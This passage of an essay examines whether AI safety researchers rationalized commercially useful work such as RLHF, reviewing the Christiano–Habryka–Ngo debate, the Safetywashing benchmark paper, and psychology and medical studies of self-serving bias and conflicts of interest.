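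He then responds to the objection that RLHF sped up AI development by making AI more profitable. He writes that RLHF wasn't that important to profits, since training models to imitate good examples works nearly as well. He adds that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer. He also compares refusing to make AI useful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public keeps resenting them.

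To his credit, he also acknowledges that if training AI on human evaluations can never work for very capable systems, most of the benefits he claims aren't real, and that this would be a powerful argument against RLHF. He doesn't believe this is so, and thinks the existing arguments make deceptive AI plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. His case depends on this question, which nobody can test until such systems exist.

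Ngo complained that the original version didn't mention ChatGPT, though it came out two months after ChatGPT's launch. The post's only mention is in a footnote that Christiano added long afterwards. But he argued about ChatGPT at length in the comments, and Ngo's essay quotes one of those comments, so Christiano didn't avoid the subject. The omission from the post itself is still strange, because ChatGPT was recent and clearly relevant.

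Habryka was very confused by Christiano's claim about the bottom line, because he thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this estimate unreasonable. He credited ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its ease of access, and the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good models had become. He thought training models to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

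Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they used numbers. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion figure an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. In the later footnote, Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over about four years, or a few days in total. He placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten.

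We can't tell who was right, because the guesses aren't based on data. But two people who had seemed to disagree about whether RLHF mattered at all turned out to disagree about the size of ChatGPT's effect, by a factor of perhaps four or eight. That is a decent result for the norm of explicit reasoning, though it required a persistent critic.

A harder problem for Christiano is whether he counted harms and benefits in the same way. Habryka recalled that people who defended RLHF before ChatGPT said it was unlikely to matter much commercially, and that their work was valuable because RLHF might well not happen without them. Now Christiano was arguing that somebody would have done it anyway. A commenter objected that, if so, his work can't have achieved much good either. Christiano held that doing things sooner matters even if they are inevitable. That answer is fair if he applies the same period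 to both harms and benefits. If he brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers gained a year to build on it and companies gained a year to sell it. He estimated the harm in days but never gave a comparable figure for the benefit.

Habryka also remembered Christiano saying that RLHF couldn't be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise capabilities researchers would already be working on it. Habryka admitted he might be misremembering. Christiano said he had always expected somebody to do RLHF sooner or later. A short, dated statement from 2019 could have shown what Christiano thought at the time.

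Christiano and Habryka disagreed in the same way about Schulman, whose team Christiano thought had built ChatGPT. Christiano was sure that Schulman would have made something equally good without the earlier RLHF work. Habryka pointed out that Schulman cared about safety too, and guessed that he would have dropped RLHF if Christiano had forcefully warned him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Nobody seems to have tried warning him, and Christiano doubted that it would have worked, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

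Ngo considers the retrospective very defensive. The post is defensive, but Christiano was more self-critical in the comments. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. So researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that worked at smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. He also thought the best case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models in the first place.

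### What the InstructGPT comparison shows

Ngo argues that RLHF mattered more than Christiano admits, and faults him for leaving a result from OpenAI out of his retrospective. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On this test, RLHF appeared to improve answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

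The comparison is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that OpenAI may have compared InstructGPT with a model that had no supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Christiano claimed that RLHF adds little to supervised fine-tuning. Ngo inserted a note into the quotation saying that the larger model had received this training, but OpenAI's sentence just says "GPT-3", which normally means the model without it. If OpenAI meant that model, the result shows that RLHF is better than no fine-tuning, which Christiano never disputed.

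The other is overfitting. The researcher Beth Barnes told Ngo that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of OpenAI's labelers, since OpenAI trained it on labelers' preferences and then had labelers judge it. Learning those tastes could raise its ratings without making it more capable. Ngo at first wrote that this didn't change his point much. When a commenter asked why, he said that even a much smaller effect would show RLHF was important, but admitted that overfitting could plausibly reduce the number a lot. He fell back on his complaint about the omission, which is fair but doesn't establish how much RLHF mattered.

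Other comparisons don't settle the question either. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, on answers that reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between the two. A user who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

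Ngo and Habryka also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for its unhinged answers. They say Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka based this on a guess by the writer Gwern, but Ngo states it as fact. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done a poor job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. Someone else suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but helps a lot to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about average quality and still have underestimated what a company needs before it will release a chatbot.

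### Evidence that the reasons were sincere

Some people with no stake in OpenAI also liked parts of this research. A commenter on *What just happened?* told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised the RLHF paper. Another pointed out that the praise was for the follow-up on summarizing text. Yudkowsky was happy that the researchers had expected their method to break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much it did. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and it moved him a bit toward thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. This evidence is limited, since Yudkowsky praised an experiment and not the decision to do it at OpenAI.

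Christiano's career also fits the sincere reading better than the cynical one. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, to return to theory. When Filan (2021) interviewed him that December about the risks of advanced AI, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later joined him there. A commenter told Ngo that these moves should surprise anyone who thinks the two men chose RLHF because they wanted to have a large influence. Ngo replied that extra prestige and money start to matter less after a few years at a lab, so such departures are not very inconsistent with his view.

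That answer makes his theory fit whatever people do, since he can say that those who stay are following money and status and those who leave have already had enough of both. He could make the theory testable by predicting how many people will leave and when. The career moves don't disprove the theory, though. They suggest that Christiano wasn't mainly after money by 2021, but wanting to be where the important work was happening could still have shaped his reasoning in 2018.

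Ngo retracted his claim that Amodei wouldn't hold back the scaling laws paper, explaining that he had no inside information and had inferred this from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. The inference was natural but quite possibly false. Much of the evidence about other people's motives in this episode consists of similar inferences, and nobody has checked most of them as closely.

Irving has come closest to a middle position. When he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, he wrote that technical safety work at labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped that the benefits would outweigh the risks and still thought the arguments for this were right in many cases, but he found them uncomfortable to live with day to day. Someone comfortable with a rationalization would probably not have written that, but someone who was beginning to doubt one might have.

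### Measuring safety research instead of arguing about it

In a 2024 paper called *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues proposed a way around such disputes by measuring how closely progress on a safety test follows progress in general capabilities. Suppose 20 models take a test of honesty and a set of general exams, and those that do best on the exams nearly always do best on honesty too. Then honesty scores will probably rise as companies build stronger models, whether or not safety researchers do anything. Tests on which stronger models do no better, or do worse, are more promising for safety researchers to work on.

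According to a comment by one of the paper's co-authors on *What just happened?*, about half the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capabilities. These included benchmarks for how well models match human preferences, which is what RLHF trains them to do. The paper recommended that researchers report this correlation instead of arguing for a benchmark's relevance in words. If OpenAI had done so in 2020, Christiano's critics could have cited that figure, and nobody would have needed to guess at his motives.

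But the number wouldn't have settled the argument. Christiano claimed that RLHF was a necessary step toward safer methods, not that it was separate from usefulness, and a correlation between today's test scores can't show whether a later step depends on an earlier one. Nor can a low correlation show that a test matters. Researchers could also choose whichever benchmark gives a flattering result, much as Ngo says they chose their counterfactuals. The findings describe models from 2024 or earlier. A reader asked the co-author for figures on models from 2025 and 2026, which would show whether the pattern has held as models have grown far more capable.

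### What the episode can show about motives

Between them, researchers gave safety reasons for building larger models, letting them browse the web, starting a rival company and using up spare hardware. When people can find a safety reason for nearly anything a lab might want to do, a researcher who gives one reveals very little about her motives. This supports Ngo's case for demanding cruxes, but it is far from enough to show that any particular person was rationalizing.

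Critics also chose this episode because it turned out to be consequential. Plenty of safety projects from those years had equally loose justifications but no commercial results, and they have received little attention. To find out whether motivated reasoning was common, one would have to look at all the projects that alignment researchers considered in, say, 2018, and check whether they accepted weaker arguments for the lucrative ones. Ngo's examples can't show this, since nearly all of them are projects that went ahead.

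The evidence also differs from person to person. Christiano wrote down his main reason before he joined OpenAI, objected internally to scaling GPT-2, gave numbers when Habryka pressed him, and left. He may have badly underestimated the commercial effect of RLHF, but this looks more like honest error than rationalization. The weakest part of his record is that he didn't criticize OpenAI publicly while he worked there, so outsiders could take his presence as an endorsement of plans he opposed. Amodei's record is harder to interpret. Each time events went against his stated plan, he ended up with more control over a larger project, but a sincere believer in that plan might have done the same.

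Better evidence probably exists. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing that AI would keep improving as companies added computing power. OpenAI presumably still has the messages in which its staff argued over WebGPT and the launch of ChatGPT. If the messages show that staff discussed overhangs and honesty at length before deciding, Ngo would have to soften his account. Christiano's defenders would have to explain why if the safety arguments appear only after the decision.

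## Experiments on whether giving reasons reduces bias

Psychologists can study motives in a laboratory without relying on old messages. They choose who has something to gain and who has to give reasons, then compare people's judgments. None of the experiments below used AI researchers, but a few come close to what Nora is expected to do under the explicit-reasoning norm.

### Litigants who listed the weaknesses in their own case

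The closest experiment is a mock lawsuit that Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) describe in *Creating Convergence*. They wanted to reduce self-serving bias, the tendency to judge a question in whatever way benefits you. In an older experiment they cite, people who had worked ten hours thought they deserved about $35 if someone who had worked seven hours got $25. When they had worked the seven hours themselves, they thought about $30 was fair for the person who had worked ten.

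The lawsuit experiment put 98 MBA students in pairs. One student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Each then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned money or grade points for guessing well. The pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The outcome counted toward their grades in a negotiation class.

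Before guessing, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs also read a short note warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their case and are then surprised by the ruling. The note asked the students to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
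| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the lists, and only one failed with them. The two sides' guesses about the judge still differed, often by a lot, but with the lists the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to name the higher figure. If something similar worked at a lab, Nora and an outside critic would still disagree about whether a model was safe, but her errors would no longer tend to favor her employer.

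The sample was small, and the paper's standard errors are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from zero to about $17,000 among students who made lists, so some bias may have remained. The students could also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, although grades and payments gave them a reason to ignore those guesses.

Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to reduce it. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues told disputants about it, but the disputants' guesses and settlement rate didn't change. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. So Nora may help her readers by admitting in her post that she owns shares, but this probably won't improve her own judgment much.

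The students also kept their lists private. The researchers considered this an advantage, because nobody could gain by manipulating a list that the other side would never see. Nora's post is public, and she knows that critics, colleagues and perhaps her employer's lawyers will read it, so she has a reason to leave out the most damaging weakness. She might do better to write a frank private list first and then show it to a few outsiders, as Habryka's preference for a small, trusted audience suggests.

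In another of the group's experiments, students who read the case before learning which side they would represent showed no self-serving bias. The researchers pointed out that real litigants can't do this, since an injured motorcyclist knows from the start which side he is on. But a safety researcher can sometimes form a judgment before having a stake in it. Nora could have written down what would make a lab job harmful before she applied for one, though if she had wanted such a job since graduate school, it may already have been too late.

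### Considering the opposite

The list of weaknesses is one version of an older technique. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases come from people failing to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments examined how people judge new evidence about a social issue and how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

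The social issue was capital punishment. People with a view on it tend to judge studies that contradict them more harshly than studies that support them. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This worked better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Babcock and colleagues report that the technique eliminated the bias in both experiments.

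Nora could use the same question on her crux about releases. If her team's findings change no releases and she is inclined to say releases were never a good measure, she can ask what she would have said if the findings had changed three. If she would have called that proof that the job was worthwhile, she should count the absence of any change against the job.

Similar instructions have reduced other errors. According to Babcock and colleagues, people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions. They also showed less hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, when they gave reasons why something else could have happened. The second exercise could help anyone writing a retrospective, because a researcher who now thinks ChatGPT's success was obvious will have trouble judging what she should have known in 2020.

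The technique has also worked on experts outside the laboratory. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) studied anchoring, in which a number someone has just heard pulls their own estimate toward it. Experts were less affected by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. This may be relevant to Kulveit's worry about beliefs that drift. If Nora's estimate of the risk fell from 20% toward her colleagues' 3% partly because she kept hearing their number, listing reasons why 3% is too low might slow the drift.

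### Arguing for the opposite of what you said

All these exercises ask people to argue against their own position. A researcher who explains why she took a job usually defends that choice, and there is good evidence that people can argue fluently and sincerely even for a position that isn't theirs.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick in a survey of moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked each to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about controversies in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenters then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

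By then a strip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different wording underneath. Two of the statements that participants read aloud now meant the opposite of what they had rated. For example, a person who had agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants caught just under half of these reversals, and those who did usually thought they had misread the question. Of all participants, 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued for the reversed position at least once, clearly enough that three independent raters all read it that way. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at catching the reversals than anyone else. Even when participants had originally chosen an extreme rating (1 or 9), they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

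This supports the critics who say that a sincere, coherent explanation reveals little about what produced a choice. The people in the park weren't lying, and their arguments matched the altered ratings in strength and direction. But the trick doesn't show that their original ratings lacked reasons. They were also answering a stranger's questions on a walk, and nothing depended on their answers. Politically active participants caught more reversals in statements about current controversies than in abstract ones, so familiarity with a subject may give some protection.

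Nobody could persuade Nora that she had turned down her job, but she could much more easily miss a gradual change in one of the beliefs behind her decision to take it, and then defend the new belief as if she had always held it. Rereading her old post would protect her from this, which is a reason to write down cruxes even if no outsider ever checks them.

### Rejecting an argument you wrote yourself

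People are better at finding flaws in reasoning when they think it is someone else's. For *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic problems. Participants chose an answer to each and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their minds.

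For one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and argument as a stranger's. The main analysis excludes the 53% who said afterward that they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. The rate was 66% when their original answer had been wrong and 41% when it had been right. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% of those who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument (69% when their original answer was wrong and 43% when it was right).

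The second experiment also measured the effect of writing an argument by itself. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing down their reasons did almost nothing to help them find their mistakes, although many saw the same mistakes when they believed a stranger had made them.

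People may stick with whichever answer they think is theirs, which probably explains part of this result, including some of the correct arguments they rejected. That tendency doesn't explain why they rejected so many more of the bad arguments. The people who noticed the switch had also been right more often, so the results apply mostly to the weaker reasoners in the group.

Trouche and colleagues connect their findings to Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning works best in dialogue. On this view, opening with a fairly weak argument is sensible, because the other person will point out its flaws and you can then improve it. Christiano's exchange with Habryka about ChatGPT went roughly this way. The theory gives a reason to prefer the public conversation Ngo demands to merely publishing reasons.

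Trouche and colleagues note that people examine an argument only superficially when they already agree with its conclusion. Nora's teammates, who made the same career choice, would therefore be poor reviewers of her post. Her harshest critics would be better at finding its errors, but they would probably also reject some of its good arguments.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Nora's defenders could reply that the people in these experiments were amateurs. LessWrong writers practice explicit reasoning for years, which might help. Professional philosophers have even more practice, since their job involves stating principles and testing them against cases.

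Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked philosophers and other people about two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man in front of it. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. But those who read about pushing first are more likely to rate the two actions alike, because they tend to condemn both.

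*The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that the order of the scenarios influenced philosophers as much as everyone else. Philosophers rated the two actions alike 54% of the time when they saw the switch first and 73% of the time when they saw the push first. Among those with a PhD and expertise in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

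The researchers then asked whether it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse, which would justify treating the switch and push cases differently. Among philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post about this result, Schwitzgebel concluded that the order had influenced some philosophers' verdicts and that they had then picked a principle to match, which would mean that philosophical training had made them better at rationalizing.

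The same two researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, didn't replicate that finding in a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second, which is no real difference. However, only 66 of the philosophers had answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. The kind of case philosophers had read about did affect their views on a different principle, about harming people face to face. So the evidence that philosophers fit their principles to their verdicts is mixed.

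Order still affected the verdicts themselves, and reflection didn't reduce the effect. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments for and against their initial view, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order swayed them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected. They were also as susceptible as others to wording. When choosing between two responses to a disaster, 79% of philosophers preferred the riskier one if the question described how many people would die, compared with 32% if it described how many would be saved.

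Reflection didn't help here even though Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also asked people to think about the other side, which makes it harder to generalize from the mock lawsuit. The litigants may have done better because they had to write down specific weaknesses, while the philosophers could wait 15 seconds without writing anything. Or listing weaknesses may work by counteracting a wish to win, which the philosophers didn't have. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the first would be easy to test by having philosophers write down their objections.

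### Whether clever people are more biased

Kulveit doubts that intelligence protects anyone from rationalizing. The best-known experiment supporting a similar view comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). Kahan, Peters and colleagues measured the numeracy, or ability to reason with numbers, of 1,111 American adults and then asked them to interpret a table of results from an invented study.

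These tables are hard to read. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 places with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 places without it and fell in 21. Crime rose in a smaller share of the places with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%), but many people see that 223 is much bigger than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

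Some of Kahan's participants saw a table about a skin cream, and the more numerate ones were more likely to read it correctly, whatever their politics. Others saw a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with the numbers arranged to support one side or the other. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and this advantage was 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 points among highly numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that highly numerate people do the hard calculation when the obvious reading goes against their politics, and otherwise settle for it.

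The 20-point difference between the two groups is the crucial result, and it had a margin of error of 16 points. Later studies have mostly failed to find it:

- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. They reported some support for the original theory, but highly numerate people were not more polarized.
- Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), having committed to their analysis in advance, and didn't reproduce the effect.
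- Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. People were more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but greater numeracy improved accuracy whether it suited them or not.
- *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a study of 1,114 people in which Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at reading tables on subjects such as masks and vaccines.

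The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is the strongest of these because of its sample and range of issues. It suggests that ability helps people reach the right answer without necessarily removing their bias. In a hypothetical example, less numerate people are right 50% of the time when the answer suits them and 30% when it doesn't, while highly numerate people are right 70% and 50%. The second group is more accurate, but both groups do 20 points better when the answer suits them.

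So there is little support for the idea that clever people are more biased than others. There is more support for the milder idea that cleverness doesn't eliminate bias, and the philosophers' results are consistent with it. Kulveit makes a different claim. He thinks that clever people's justifications are more convincing, which these experiments didn't measure because participants picked an answer and never had to defend it. Someone could test his claim by asking people of varying ability to justify a choice that the experimenter had secretly influenced, and then asking readers to guess which justifications were honest.

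### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Some experiments also support Nora's colleague with the unexplained hunch. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts less than students who just tasted them. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter, and then adjust their opinion to fit. In a 1993 follow-up by Wilson and several colleagues, students who had to explain their preferences among some posters chose differently from other students and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

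This is roughly what critics fear will happen if a community demands cruxes from people who rely on tacit judgment. But the studies are much weaker evidence about research judgment than about judging jam. Students have years of practice at tasting food and get immediate feedback, while a researcher may wait a decade to learn whether a hunch about alignment was right. Both studies also came from the same research group. Participants in both explained their tastes, so neither study shows what happens when people list reasons why they might be wrong.

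The effect of giving reasons can depend on the audience. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that people think more carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and sound reasoning and whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their opinions toward it. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

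Nora's LessWrong post does not meet most of these conditions. She wrote it after taking the job, and she has a good idea of what her colleagues and critics think. A conversation with an informed stranger while she was still deciding would have come much closer to meeting them.

### From a classroom exercise to a career

Writing down specific reasons why one's own side might be wrong reduced bias the most. Outside readers who disagreed also caught errors that the writer had missed. Warnings about bias and general advice to reflect did little. Writing arguments for a conclusion one had already reached also did little, and most posts about taking a job at an AI lab consist largely of such arguments.

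Cruxes are somewhat better, because they at least name something that could go wrong. But a crux describes a future event that would change Nora's mind, while the litigants had to identify existing weaknesses in their case. Nora could truthfully promise to leave if her findings changed no releases by 2028 without considering whether her lab is using her work to reassure regulators today. The norm would be closer to what worked in the experiment if people also had to give the three best reasons to think their current choice is a mistake.

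It is less clear that the exercise would work as well on her. The fact that the litigants were students is probably not the main difficulty. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced negotiators and trial lawyers have self-serving biases too, and the anchoring study suggests that at least some experts benefit from arguing against a number. Pay and time seem more serious. The students stood to gain a slightly better grade, and they made their guesses in the same session as their lists. Nora may own millions of dollars in shares and will spend years with people who think her job is a good idea. Nobody knows whether a list that she wrote in her first week would still affect her thinking in her third year. (Experiments with paid auditors come closer to her financial position.)

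The litigants also knew that a judge had already settled the amount, whereas no one will ever rule on Nora's counterfactuals. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even lawyers would learn from experience, because a lawyer who loses can blame the judge. A lab researcher can similarly blame bad luck, or say that things would have been worse without her.

A funder could run a better experiment cheaply by asking 200 people with offers from labs to predict events with clear answers, such as whether the lab will delay a model for safety reasons within a year. A random half would first list reasons why taking the job might be a mistake. Every six months, all participants, including those who turned the offers down, would make new predictions, and the same half would write new lists first. If the people who joined became too optimistic about their employers, but those who wrote lists became less so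 than the others, that would be evidence that the technique works on the people it is meant for.

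## How payment shapes experts' published conclusions

The students in the mock lawsuit had little more than a grade at stake. In medicine and accounting, companies pay experts whose opinions affect the companies' profits, and researchers have compared those experts' conclusions with other people's. Medical researchers also follow much of the explicit-reasoning norm, since they publish their evidence and arguments for others to check.

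### Two answers from one body of research

For a 1998 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 reviews, from 1980 to 1995, of research on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. A review draws an overall conclusion from the existing studies on a question, so the reviewers had much the same evidence available. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* summarized the results.

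| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Concluded "harmful" | Share concluding "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75. Authors with industry ties were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm. Barnes and Bero calculated an odds ratio of 88, which takes into account each review's quality, topic and year, and whether it was peer reviewed. Without those adjustments, the odds ratio is about 94. BMJ reported the result as "88 times more likely", which confuses odds with probability.

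Of the factors Barnes and Bero checked, including the quality of the reviews, only industry ties predicted the conclusion. Someone who knew only about those ties could have guessed 94 of the 106 conclusions correctly. But three-quarters of the reviews didn't disclose who had paid for them. Few review authors had searched the literature systematically, so most were free to choose which studies to discuss.

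These numbers don't show that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies had good reason to look for scientists who already doubted the danger, just as a lab may hire people who already approve of the lab. A reader deciding how far to trust a review can ignore whether payment changed the reviewer's mind or went to someone who already agreed, but the difference matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether Nora's shares will change her judgment.

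*Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) examined what authors had written about the safety of a common class of blood pressure drugs. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to a company that made them, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Supporters were also more likely to have ties to at least one drug company, whether or not it made these drugs. Payment from a company that doesn't make the drugs is no reason to praise them, so the pattern may partly reflect that doctors who like drugs in general also like working with the companies that sell them.

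### Fair trials of convenient questions

Clinical trials leave less room for opinion than reviews do, because researchers decide in advance what to measure, but sponsorship still predicts their outcomes. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, so if 60% of independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 80% of sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on conclusions as low quality, though the evidence on whether products worked is better.

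Standard checks for bias didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and did better at concealing who was getting which drug. But their conclusions matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. A careful reader can catch this kind of bias by comparing a paper's conclusions with its results, which is a good reason to require experts to show the evidence behind their conclusions.

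Bias in the choice of question is much harder to catch. Suppose a company tests a full dose of its own drug against a low dose of a rival's. It can randomize the patients properly, do the arithmetic correctly and draw a conclusion that follows from the results. But it should have tested both drugs at full dose, and the paper has no results from that trial for readers to compare.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs, often other statins. The drug under test did better in 49% of the trials and worse in 15%, and results tended to favor the sponsor's drug. Nearly all the trials (189) measured a stand-in such as cholesterol levels instead of outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Industry funded at least 95 of the trials, but only 20 of those papers explained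 the sponsor's role.

Publishing a trial's protocol doesn't seem to remove the tendency for results to favor the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. They also did so in 90% of trials whose full protocol was available and 84% of those whose protocol was not, a difference that could easily be chance. Bias may not explain all of these favorable results, because companies have little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug they expect to fail.

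Commercial interest doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal experiments and found larger benefits in those without industry sponsorship. Companies may be more cautious in their estimates at this stage because overestimating a drug would lead them to waste a lot of money testing it on people. Even so, conclusions favored the statin in 18 of 19 sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 nonsponsored studies. An AI lab may likewise want its internal tests of a model to be accurate and still describe the results generously in public.

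### Auditors with an imaginary client

These comparisons can't show whether payment changed researchers' conclusions or sponsors hired researchers who already agreed with them, because nobody assigned researchers to sponsors at random. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, came close to such an assignment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five difficult cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside investor who was considering buying into it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

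The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed by too little to rule out chance. But the clients were imaginary, no money was at stake and nobody had to justify an answer. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

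Moore and his co-authors then ran an experiment with real money. A buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a company. Each agent also privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million. The sellers' agents guessed $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents had nothing to gain from slanting these private estimates, so they presumably believed them.

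How the agents were paid made little difference. Some got a flat $9 and others got more if their client did well, but even those on flat pay favored their client. This supports the Anthropic employee's view that other pressures distort judgment more than equity does. It also suggests that a lab could pay its safety staff entirely in cash and they would still favor the lab. The experiment is weak evidence that equity is harmless, though, because it had only 56 agents, split across six conditions, and the money at stake was a few dollars, not millions.

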